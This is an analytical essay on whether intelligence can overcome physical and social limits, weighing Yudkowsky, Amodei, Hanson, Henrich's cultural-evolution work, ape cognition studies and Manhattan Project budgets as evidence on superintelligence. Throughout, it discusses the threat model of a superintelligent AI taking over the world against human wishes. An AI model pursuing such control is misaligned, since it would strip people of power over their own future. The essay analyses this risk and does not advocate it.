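# Can intelligence overcome physical and social limits?

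## The claim that intelligence is a general source of power

Humans have built nuclear weapons, wiped out smallpox and walked on the Moon, and no other species has done anything comparable. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) attribute this difference to intelligence, meaning roughly the ability to learn, predict, plan and invent across many kinds of problem, including social ones. Some also argue that a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, could take over the world, meaning that it could gain control of the world's decisive resources against human wishes, whether or not humans survived. Critics reply that bombs, vaccines and rockets also required labour, materials, experiments, time and the cooperation of many people, none of which thinking alone supplies. The dispute is about how much power intelligence gives, where power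 means the ability to change the world as one intends, even when others resist.

The best-known statement of the first view is *The Power of Intelligence* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The story in MIRI's edition of the essay begins five million years ago. Predators have teeth and claws, their prey evolve shells, horns and venom, and the predators evolve ways around these. This goes on for ages without a winner. Then a soft-bodied species appears with no armour, claws or venom. Its fingers are too weak to break a tree and far too big to alter DNA. Its body can't get hot enough to melt metal, and it has no steel with which to cut stone. A sensible observer would have wrongly concluded that such an animal could never do these things, or could do them only after millions of years of further evolution.

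The animal's advantage was its brain, and Yudkowsky argues that the same brain lies behind all of its later achievements, however different they are: "one trick cured smallpox and built airplanes and cultivated wheat and tamed fire." He therefore treats intelligence as a general source of power, whereas a claw or a venom is good for one job. For the same reason, he has little patience with people who think an AI could do nothing interesting over the internet until somebody built it a robot body. He thinks they are repeating the observer's mistake.

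He answers two familiar objections by pointing to human invention. When people say that intelligence is no match for a gun, he replies that humans had to invent guns. He responds similarly to those who ask where an AI would get money, saying that humans invented money too and that it works because they keep believing in it.

These answers explain much about where guns come from, but they are rather poor replies to the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun. Someone who says this is usually picturing a clever, unarmed person in a room with an armed one, and it doesn't help the unarmed person that intelligent people invented the gun over several centuries. The money example has a similar problem. A banknote buys bread because the baker will accept it, and no single mind, however good, could have brought that about.

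### Two claims, and two meanings of one word

The two questions involve different claims. The historical claim is that intelligence explains why humans, and no other species, built bombs, vaccines and spacecraft. The marginal claim is that making one agent more intelligent, with everything else unchanged, makes it much more powerful. The argument for takeover depends on something like the marginal claim, but most of the evidence people offer for it supports the historical claim.

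The historical claim can be true even if the marginal claim is false. The historical claim compares having an input with lacking it. The marginal claim is about the effect of giving more of that input to an agent that already has some, which depends on the agent's other resources. For example, water explains why a valley has farms and the desert next to it has none, but a farmer whose fields are already wet gains nothing from a second river. Similarly, chimpanzees could never make a nuclear bomb from uranium ore, but even a physicist twice as good as any living one couldn't make one without ore.

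None of this shows that the marginal claim is false. Returns to an input need not fall, and the human case gives some reason to think that returns to intelligence once rose steeply. GOOD's *Why the Fuss About Intelligence*, a popular account of the same argument, points out that humans took control of a four-billion-year-old biosphere in a few tens of thousands of years. An observer who had watched apes and predicted modest gains from a somewhat better brain would have been badly wrong. Yudkowsky makes the related point that when people can't picture how a greater intelligence would achieve something, this reflects their imagination and doesn't settle whether it can be done. He is right that this failure doesn't justify confidence that the thing is impossible, but it doesn't support confidence that it is possible either, since people would also fail to imagine a route if none existed.

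The word "intelligence" is also ambiguous. It can mean the ability of one mind or everything that brains do. Yudkowsky leans towards the wide sense when he mocks people who contrast intelligence with charisma, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys". GOOD more explicitly counts every useful skill that people perform with their brains. On that reading, the historical claim is very nearly true by definition, because persuading, trading, commanding and trusting all happen in brains. Brains also maintain cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent, and hold tacit knowledge, the practical skill that a welder or a surgeon learns by doing and would struggle to write down.

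But the more broadly intelligence is defined, the less we can infer from the claim about a single very clever machine. In the broad sense, the intelligence that put people on the Moon included the thinking of hundreds of thousands of people and of the earlier generations they drew on. One agent does not acquire all that by being cleverer than its neighbours. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, objects more bluntly that intelligence can be used to explain anything. It contrasts the word with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it is fast is informative, since it might instead have won through a head start or because its rivals weren't trying. Likewise, if intelligence is to explain the bomb or the vaccine, it should be possible for them to have come about mainly through something else.

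The definition at the start of this section counts the skill of persuading people as intelligence, because an agent could have more or less of it. It treats the people themselves, their labour and their consent as complements, which are separate inputs that intelligence needs to have any effect. The bottleneck is the complement that limits the result at a given moment.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

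In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks how much difference more intelligence would make. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, acts through a computer as a remote worker would, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He rejects two extreme views of what would follow. One is that such a system would transform the world within seconds or days. He thinks this is wrong because hardware takes time to build and biological experiments take time to run; intelligence, he writes, "isn't magic fairy dust". The other is that data and society limit progress so tightly that better-than-human thinking would add very little. He finds this equally implausible because he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very able people would make much faster progress.

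To analyze what lies between, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, the marginal returns to pilots are low because hiring more of them does little for it. Amodei wants people to ask about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more an agent achieves, at a given task and over a given period, when its intelligence rises and the other inputs stay fixed. He lists five things that limit intelligence or complement it, and he calls the list a guess.

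The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells divide and animals age at their own pace, people take time to answer, and scientists often have to run experiments in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. A large project may therefore have a minimum duration, however much intelligence is applied to it.

The next limit is the need for data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

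Intrinsic complexity is another limit. In a chaotic system, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially, so even enormous gains in precision extend forecasts only a little. If the error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by about ten days, and measurements a million times more precise extend it by about twenty.

The fourth item is constraints from humans, such as legal requirements on clinical trials, people's unwillingness to change their habits, and the behaviour of governments. Amodei mentions nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but that regulation or misplaced fear held back. The last item is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, which limits how much computation can happen in a given space.

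The fourth of these five limits, human constraints, would work differently for an AI attempting a takeover. Amodei is describing an AI that shares human aims and so respects the law. An AI attempting a takeover would not feel bound by trial regulations, but it would face people trying to stop it, which the developer of a new drug mostly does not. People would constrain it more by opposing it than by delaying it, and the list does not show whether that would make the constraint weaker or stronger.

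Amodei also thinks that many of the limits weaken over time. Researchers might use intelligence to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, to build an instrument that collects missing data, or to help reform the clinical trial system. In his account, other factors hold intelligence back heavily at first, but it "increasingly routes around" them later, except for physical laws, which stay fixed. His optimistic forecasts for medicine depend on this step, which is the most important in his account and also the least exact, because he gives no general rule for how quickly a limit weakens. Readers could accept his five factors and still disagree about whether getting around the limits will take weeks or decades.

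The same uncertainty applies to the growth of intelligence itself. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* takes up the mathematician I. J. Good's thesis that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, until the result vastly exceeded human intelligence. Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to produce more. Amodei also expects AI systems to help build better ones, but he thinks this will matter less than people imagine because the better systems will run into the same non-intellectual limits outside AI. Both accept that marginal returns are the right thing to ask about, but they disagree about how large those returns are.

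### Amdahl's law

For one simple case there is an exact answer. Computer engineers use a rule known as Amdahl's law to work out what a faster component does for a whole machine, and it applies to projects just as well. Let *p* be the share of a project's original time that goes into one part of the work, and let *s* be the factor by which that part gets faster. The whole project then becomes *S* times as fast, where

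S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This follows from arithmetic. If the original duration is 1, the untouched part still takes 1 − p and the faster part now takes p/s. *S* is the old duration divided by the new one.

Suppose a project takes ten years, with three years (30%) spent thinking and seven spent building, testing and waiting. If the thinking goes twice as fast, the project takes 8.5 years, which makes it 1.18 times as fast. If the thinking goes ten times as fast, the project takes 7.3 years, or 1.37 times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would still leave seven years of other work, so the project can never go more than about 1.43 times as fast. Going from ten times human speed to infinite speed saves less than four months. If thinking had filled nine of the ten years, the maximum speedup would have been a factor of ten, so the limit depends heavily on *p*, the fraction of the project's time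 spent thinking.

It hangs even more on the seven years, which the law takes as given. Suppose that better thinking, as opposed to merely faster thinking, turns up a design that needs half as much building and testing. The project now takes three and a half years and is almost three times as fast. This doesn't break Amdahl's law, because the law only describes doing the same work with one part speeded up, and here the work has changed. The bound of 1.43 holds for as long as the way of working stays the same. (It can also be too generous. The formula assumes that the parts follow one another, and engineers who do their thinking while the concrete sets would save less than three years by thinking instantly.)

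In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) builds a model around Amodei's question that shows how much even a modest change in how research is done can matter. He treats research as a set of tasks, some for machines and some for people, and progress as an average of the output on all of them. The kind of average determines how strong the bottlenecks are. A huge success at one task pulls up an ordinary average, but the weakest tasks dominate a harmonic average, which is the kind in Amdahl's law. Economists describe this difference using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another in production. For the harmonic average it is one half, which is low.

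Jones then supposes that a third of research spending goes to machines and that these machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. Progress per dollar rises by a factor of 2.25. Amdahl's law with p = 1/3 accounts for a factor of 1.5. Because the machines are infinitely productive, a laboratory can also spend its machine budget on people instead, which buys 50% more labour and multiplies progress by another 1.5. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the others are done by equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges, the total factor drops to 1.44.

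The figures change greatly once AI also takes over work that people now do. If machines are infinitely good and do a quarter of the human tasks, the ceiling in Jones's model is a factor of 4. If they do nine tenths, it is 225. In this model, then, the range of tasks an AI can do matters far more than how well it does any of them, which gives both sides some support. A superintelligence that could only think would soon hit a ceiling in most fields, but one that could also do or direct the laboratory work would not hit it for a long time.

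How closely real research follows a harmonic average is an empirical question. Jones cites an earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found values close to a harmonic average for the median of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study covered differences between people on a team rather than between machines, so its evidence is indirect. His everyday example may be more persuasive. A computer does in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly that fast.

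### Four questions for a historical case

Achievements like the atomic bomb, the vaccines and the Moon landings can require both intelligence and factories. Arguments about them tend to go wrong by treating the two as rival explanations. Four narrower questions are more useful.

1. Was the idea necessary?
2. What share of the effort was thinking?
3. What had to wait for physical or human processes?
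4. Could a better idea have reduced the labour or the waiting?

A yes to the first question supports only the historical claim. If no amount of labour would have produced something without a certain insight, then intelligence was indispensable, but materials such as steel may have been indispensable too.

The answer to the second question is Amdahl's *p*, which can usually be given only as a range because thinking may take up much of a project's time but little of its budget. Wages also overstate spending on thinking. Jones puts them at about two thirds of research spending in rich countries, but a good part of that pays people to run equipment, look after animals and fill in forms.

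The third question is how short the schedule can be. It takes time for a furnace to heat up, for a patient to recover or not, and for a parliament to vote. Some of these waits overlap, so only the durations of those that must happen one after another add together.

The fourth question matters most for superintelligence and is the hardest to answer, since it is about something that did not happen. But there is sometimes evidence. Rival teams may have tried an easier method at the time, or the components of one may have been available but unused. Amodei notes, for example, that biologists had known about the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could edit genes with it. Such a delay suggests that smarter people could have made the discovery sooner. The evidence is weaker when people later found an easier method using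 instruments that the first team lacked, because the method may have depended on those instruments, and a smarter team without them might also have had to do it the slow way.

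## How humans came to dominate other animals

Chimpanzees' survival now depends largely on human decisions. People decide which forests to fell, where to put reserves and whether to enforce the laws against hunting, and chimpanzees have no comparable influence on people. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains. Many writers on AI conclude from these facts that a machine much smarter than humans would control humanity's future as humans control the chimpanzees'. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online essay, calls this analogy "pretty compelling" before questioning it.

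The comparison supports the historical claim, since something about humans let them dominate other animals. Whether it also supports the marginal claim depends on what that was. If humans are powerful because each of them has a better brain, a still better brain might bring a similar jump in power. But if their power comes mainly from knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations, a better brain alone might bring much less.

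### The growth of the brain as evidence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky uses the evolution of hominids (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) as evidence of what better brains bring. He puts human brains at around four times the size of chimpanzee brains, a little above the usual figure, but he thinks size explains little of the difference between the species. Natural selection can enlarge an organ quickly when the pressure is strong, so if a scaled-up ape brain had been enough, modern humans would probably have evolved in much less time. He concludes that most of the difference lies in the brain's algorithms, or how it processes information.

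Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to functions such as the immune system. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little to the animal, selection would favour saving the energy, and brains would shrink. Hominid brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. He adds that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so returns to better cognition do not seem to have fallen off sharply. Since natural selection works by random mutation and has no foresight, he expects that a machine able to redesign its own mind could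 make similar gains much faster.

Yudkowsky admits that the evidence is limited. The most impressive cases all come from one species, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, which suggests no strong recent selection for brain size.

The energy argument also shows only that the extra thinking was useful, not what it was useful for. Bigger brains made up for the energy they used by increasing the number of surviving offspring, but the takeover argument depends on their having increased power over the world. An animal can leave more offspring by outwitting its neighbours even if the species as a whole gets no better at anything. And a brain that was good at learning from others would have made up for its energy use just as well as one that was good at working things out alone.

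### Knowledge that accumulates

Humans with roughly modern anatomy have existed for about 300,000 years, but they have farmed for only about 12,000 of those and had steam engines for about 300. For most of their history, people had brains much like today's and no writing, metal or cities. In *Better without AI* (2023), the writer David Chapman argues from this that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that cultural evolution, rather than any rise in innate intelligence, later made the difference. He is surely right about the industrial revolution, which happened much too fast for genetic change to explain more than a little of it. But he underestimates early humans, who had spread through deserts, forests and tundra with fire, spears and sewn clothing long before anyone farmed, which no other ape has managed.

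The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson have worked out in detail how knowledge of this kind builds up. A child copies how an adult makes arrows. Most copies are slightly worse, but now and then somebody makes a better arrow, by luck or by thought. Other people notice whose arrows fly well and copy those. The improvement survives its inventor, and the next improvement starts from there. After a hundred generations the group may have a method that no single member could have invented and that nobody fully understands. Michael Muthukrishna, a psychologist who works with Henrich, describes a society as a "collective brain" whose inventiveness depends on how many people it connects and how faithfully they learn from each other.

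Vinding (2020) uses this history to argue against the analogy with machines in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. He argues that symbolic language and cumulative technology were steps from none to some. Chimpanzees have no physics, whereas humans can already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a greater mind could only refine those predictions. Similarly, humans once used no energy beyond their food and now harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. A greater mind could harvest more, but it couldn't repeat the step from none to some. He also points out that most of this change happened between early humans and present ones, long after the split from chimpanzees.

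A step from nothing can happen only once, but later steps need not be small. By Vinding's standard, nuclear physics was a refinement of an existing science, yet it greatly changed the balance of power between those who could use it and those who couldn't. Yudkowsky similarly replies that every invention is a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and that this is no reason to expect inventions to stop at the human level.

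### Explorers who starved among well-fed people

If accumulated knowledge matters so much, intelligent people who lack it should do badly. Henrich collects cases of this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), several of them involving European explorers.

In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two British naval ships into the Arctic in search of the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died. Inuit lived in the same region by catching seals at breathing holes in the ice, sewing clothes from caribou skin, building snow houses and burning seal fat for heat. Franklin's men spent well over a year in the ice without working out such methods. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen wintered on the island half a century later, he learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and eventually sailed on through the passage. The comparison is imperfect, because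 Franklin's party was too large for the local game to feed easily, and illness may have weakened the men before hunger did.

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek, on their way back from crossing Australia. The local Yandruwandha people made flour from a fern called nardoo. The three men made nardoo flour too, ate plenty of it and grew steadily weaker. Burke and Wills died, while King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived until a search party found him. A likely explanation is that nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and that the Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that removed most of the danger. Nobody in 1861 knew that vitamins existed, so their method must have worked without anyone understanding why.

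The explorers had the same kind of brain as the people around them and strong reasons to think hard, so the obvious difference was knowledge. The cases are weaker evidence about what a much greater intelligence would have done in their place. It might have worked out how to hunt seals. It might also have asked for lessons much earlier, which the explorers could have done too.

Tasmania may show the same process in reverse. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the several thousand Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have since found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but stopped doing both some thousands of years ago.

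In a 2004 paper Henrich explained this by the size of the population. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short by an amount α. Copies also vary, to a degree β, so that a few turn out better than the original. The more learners there are, the better the best copy is likely to be. If *N* is the number of learners and *z* the average level of skill, the model gives a change in each generation of

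Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill therefore grows only if *N* is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). This threshold is about 620 people for a fairly easy skill (α/β = 7) and about 4,550 for a harder one (α/β = 9). An isolated group of 2,000 would keep the easy skill and slowly lose the hard one, even though nobody in it had become less intelligent.

Other researchers dispute this explanation. Tasmanians may have given up fishing because seals and land animals provided more food for the effort, and Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the wider evidence does not link tool complexity to population size. The model is a good account of how a society could lose a skill without becoming less intelligent, but Tasmania is weak evidence that this has happened.

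### Children and apes on the same tests

If humans differ from other animals mainly because they learn from each other, as the cultural explanation holds, small children should outperform apes at social tasks before they do at other tasks, whereas they should be ahead at all kinds of tasks if humans simply have more general intelligence.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia and were used to people. The children had been talking for about a year and were years away from school. Each participant did 16 tasks with one experimenter, which took three to five hours spread over several days. Ten of the tasks were about the physical world (space, quantities, and cause and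 effect). The other six were about communicating, learning from a demonstration, and understanding what somebody sees or intends. The table gives the percentage of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Tracking a reward after its hiding place moves | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Tracking a reward moved out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
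| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Understanding a cue to where a reward is | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Gesturing to obtain a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Following somebody's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, though each did better on some. The chimpanzees were slightly better at adding quantities and much better at using a stick. The children did better on five of the six social tasks, all except gesturing. The widest gap was in copying. According to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007), a news report on the study, children shown how to get a prize out of a tube followed the experimenter's example, while apes bit the tube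 or tried to break it.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that children use these to learn their other skills. The result is striking, but much of it depends on the copying task. The social average gives equal weight to copying, communication and understanding other minds, and the copying score comes from only three trials per participant. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still clear but no longer overwhelming.

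Scores on the physical tasks were not exactly equal either, since children did better at three of the four tasks on cause and effect, all but the one with the stick. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans might be especially good at grasping hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Having human experimenters may also have helped the children, although earlier studies using the same social tasks had found no significant effect of having a human partner.

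Later work makes it harder to treat equal scores as equal intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave these tests to 18 macaques and baboons and, to their surprise, got results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* extends the comparison to a bird with a far smaller brain. These species may be about equally capable, or the tests may be too coarse to tell them apart. Chimpanzees may also understand other minds better than the 2007 scores suggest. The review *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards where somebody wrongly believed an object to be, even though they knew it had gone.

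Age is a further limitation. The children's brains were still maturing, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. A general advantage in reasoning that develops later in childhood would not have shown up in the study. Older children would show it, but they would also have had years of teaching, and it would be very hard to say how much the teaching had contributed.

### Whether culture needs a better brain

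One reply to the cultural explanation is that chimpanzees also live in groups and pass on some habits, yet they have never built up a technology, so some difference in human brains must have made accumulation possible. Yudkowsky argues that even if a device could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's, chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years.

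Yudkowsky argued the point at length with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains both exchanges. Yudkowsky's strongest evidence was the similarity between humans and chimpanzees. They share about 95% of their DNA and have almost the same brain areas, yet only humans do science. He also mentioned Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among researchers and learned a remarkable amount by watching them teach his mother, but never learned to do science despite all this exposure to human culture.

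Hanson agreed that something had changed in humans, but thought it need not have been a great improvement in thinking. He argued that culture gives only small benefits until a species can pass on knowledge precisely enough, and then the benefits grow. Language, free hands and wide ranges took humans over that threshold. He noted that this change didn't immediately let humans support a larger population, and only made their ability to do so grow faster, as one would expect from a better way of spreading innovations. He also attributed chimpanzees' absence from the human economy to their temperament, since most animals won't take orders and people have domesticated very few.

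Temperament may explain why people don't use chimpanzees as porters, but it doesn't explain why chimpanzees don't do science. When Yudkowsky asked whether tame chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson answered that laboratories had other jobs for them. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on this narrower question. The copying results also partly support him, because they show a large difference between the species well before children start school.

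But that difference is largely in learning from others, as we would expect if the cultural explanation is right. The abilities to learn from others and to solve problems may also have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo orangutans from Sumatra, whose wild relatives are sociable, with ones from Borneo, whose wild relatives are more solitary. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, although both groups lived in similar conditions. Forss and colleagues suggest that animals with more chances to learn from others evolve to be better at every kind of learning. The study compared only two species, so some other difference between them could be responsible. Still, if the same thing happened in humans, culture helped produce the better brains it depended on.

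It makes little sense to divide human dominance into a share from brains and a share from culture, since the Moon landing required both. But nearly all of the enormous growth in human power since the first farms must have come from accumulated knowledge, larger populations and better tools, because brains have changed little in that time. Yudkowsky says much the same about the last thousand years. He thinks the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because there has been time for a long series of discoveries, each of which had to wait for earlier ones.

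### What the explanations predict for AI

An AI system might start with most of what humans have written and share what one instance learns with all the others. Language models already start with much of the written record, whereas the machine in the scenario Hanson argued against in 2011 started out knowing almost nothing.

If humans rose because of better individual brains, an AI system's power would depend mostly on how well it thinks. Two systems with the same knowledge could differ hugely in power because one had a better design, and each further improvement in design could bring another jump. This prediction most directly supports the argument that AI could take over.

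If humans came to dominate through culture, and culture's great step can happen only once, the written record gives the system little advantage, because people have the same record as well as factories and trained workers. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding expects that even a million times more agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy. Vinding also argues that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would drive no faster and their power stations would produce no more electricity. They could try to improve these machines, but many already run at 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency physics allows, which leaves room for only one or two doublings.

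The cultural explanation can also support the idea that AI would have an advantage over humans. Human teaching is slow and loses a lot, and an expert's skill largely dies with the expert. Yudkowsky suggests that humans may be only 1% of the way over the threshold of communication, and that AI systems able to copy complete skills would be much further over it. He considers the objection that going from no sharing to a little might matter far more than going from a little to perfect sharing. He replies that later steps may matter a lot too, since the printing press seems to have brought greater returns than speech or writing, though it came long after both.

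Copying digital minds would lower the cost of expertise. Carl Shulman, who contributed to the Hanson and Yudkowsky volume, observes that educating each digital copy of a human mind separately would be wasteful when an owner could educate one and then duplicate it. A training course too expensive for any single worker would be cheap per copy if its cost were spread over a million copies.

In Henrich's model, exact copying would remove the loss α, so no skill would decay however few instances there were. But it would also remove the variation β, the source of improvements. Identical copies would have to find new methods by trying different things, and since they think alike, they might all overlook the same possibilities. Combining what instances have learned is also harder than copying one of them. If a thousand instances each learn something different, duplicating any one leaves out what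 the other 999 have learned, so their developer needs some way to merge the lessons.

The written record also doesn't contain everything that people know. Franklin's ships carried well over a thousand books, but Inuit hunters had the knowledge and skills that could have fed the crew. An AI system would have to acquire such tacit knowledge by watching, asking or practising, no faster than the people and materials involved allow. Its advantage is that one instance might be able to learn a skill for all the others.

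An innovator's lead also depends on whether others can adopt the improvement. Hanson observes that chimpanzees couldn't copy what made humans successful, whereas many of the first farmers' neighbours took up farming, and latecomers to industry also did well. Yudkowsky replies that a human brain can't install a better algorithm from an AI. Hanson answers that other AI systems could, and asks why one system's discoveries wouldn't soon spread to the rest. If they did, no single system would be as far ahead of the others as humans are of chimpanzees, though all of them together might still leave humans behind.

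## The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb began as an idea about neutrons and became one of the largest industrial projects of the Second World War. People who see intelligence as the source of power tend to emphasize the idea, while skeptics tend to emphasize the factories needed to build it.

### From an idea to a decision

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". At about the same time the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way to do it. If an atom of some element split when a neutron hit it and released two neutrons, those two could split two more atoms, and so on. A large enough mass of the element would sustain this chain reaction, which could run industry or power a bomb. Szilard did not know whether any element behaved like this. The physicist B. Cameron Reed has collected Szilard's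 recollection along with many others from the history of the bomb project.

In December 1938 scientists in Germany discovered fission, the splitting of uranium by neutrons. By March 1939 Szilard had observed that fission releases more neutrons. That August he wrote a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, warning President Roosevelt that an extremely powerful bomb might be possible. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, Roosevelt responded by forming an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which first met in October 1939.

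It was still unclear whether a bomb could be small enough to use. Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, took up this question in early 1940. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits most readily. Frisch said to Peierls, "Suppose someone gave you a quantity of pure 235 isotope of uranium," and asked what would happen. They roughly calculated that a bomb would need an amount that an aircraft could carry, and in March they explained this in a memorandum for the British government. The Frisch-Peierls memorandum is a clear example of thought changing what people believed to be possible. But Frisch's question assumed that the hardest part of the work, producing pure uranium-235, was already done. Nobody had any, and plants for producing it would later take up more than half of the American project's money.

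American scientists took longer to be convinced. In November 1941 a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton reported that a uranium-235 bomb was as sure to work as any untried prediction could be. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, told Roosevelt that production looked more certain than before. Roosevelt answered two days later that he wanted the work pushed and that time was "very much of the essence". The US Army then took charge of building the bomb through its new Manhattan Engineer District, under General Leslie Groves.

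Roosevelt's answer came about 39 months after the discovery of fission. The first test explosion followed about 40 months later, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

### The cost and the workforce

In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian of science Alex Wellerstein (2013) examined how the project spent its money up to the end of 1945.

| Site or purpose | Main work | Cost in millions of dollars | Share of total |
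|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Producing uranium-235 | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Producing plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials | Mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing the bombs | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | A back-up for the reactors | 27 | 1% |
| Total | | 1,890 | 100% |

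Nearly three quarters of this money was spent on plant, which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and other one-off costs, and the rest on operations. The United States was therefore paying for a system that could keep making bombs. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, divides the total by the four bombs produced to get an average of $5 billion each in 1996 prices, but a fifth bomb would have cost far less. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves expected to have another bomb ready within about a week.

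The country could afford all this, since it spent more than three times as much on tanks. Popular accounts put Oak Ridge's electricity use at a seventh of the national supply, but Wellerstein cites records that Reed found, which suggest it was about 0.9%.

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) takes its workforce figures from a once-secret personnel report. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Less than two years earlier, the project had been little more than plans on paper. Los Alamos and its associated sites accounted for a couple of thousand people at most.

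Writers usually quote the peak, but it counts only the people employed at one moment. Cumulative employment counts everybody who ever worked on the project, and it can be far higher if people keep leaving. A firm with 100 jobs that replaces 17 workers a month will have employed 304 people after a year, though never more than 100 at once. On the Manhattan Project, construction workers left at an average rate of 17% a month at Oak Ridge and 20% at Hanford. Wellerstein applies a rate of about 17% to the whole project and estimates that about 485,000 people in all had worked on it by August 1945. (He counts hires, so a person who was hired twice appears twice.)

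Neither figure measures the amount of work. At that rate of turnover, an average job lasted about six months, so building the first bombs took very roughly 200,000 person-years of labour.

The bomb project used most of its money and labour late. The Army's Manhattan District had spent about $16 million by the end of 1942 and $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, according to monthly accounts from the official history that the historian Stan Norris posted in a comment on Wellerstein's article. Physicists took half the time between the discovery of fission and the bomb to establish that a bomb was possible, and those years accounted for hardly any of the spending.

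### Mukunda's argument from the budget

In autumn 2026 Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, used these figures to argue that AI has less potential than many people hope or fear. In a Bloomberg column, republished in The Korea Times as *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, he says AI companies tacitly assume that intelligence is all one needs. Amodei has written of AI as a country of geniuses in a datacentre. Mukunda replies that the United States "ran that experiment at Los Alamos", where it gathered some of the best physicists alive. The laboratory took 4% of the budget, while 80% went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. He concludes that an advantage in thinking is not an army, a power grid or a supply chain, and can't build them overnight.

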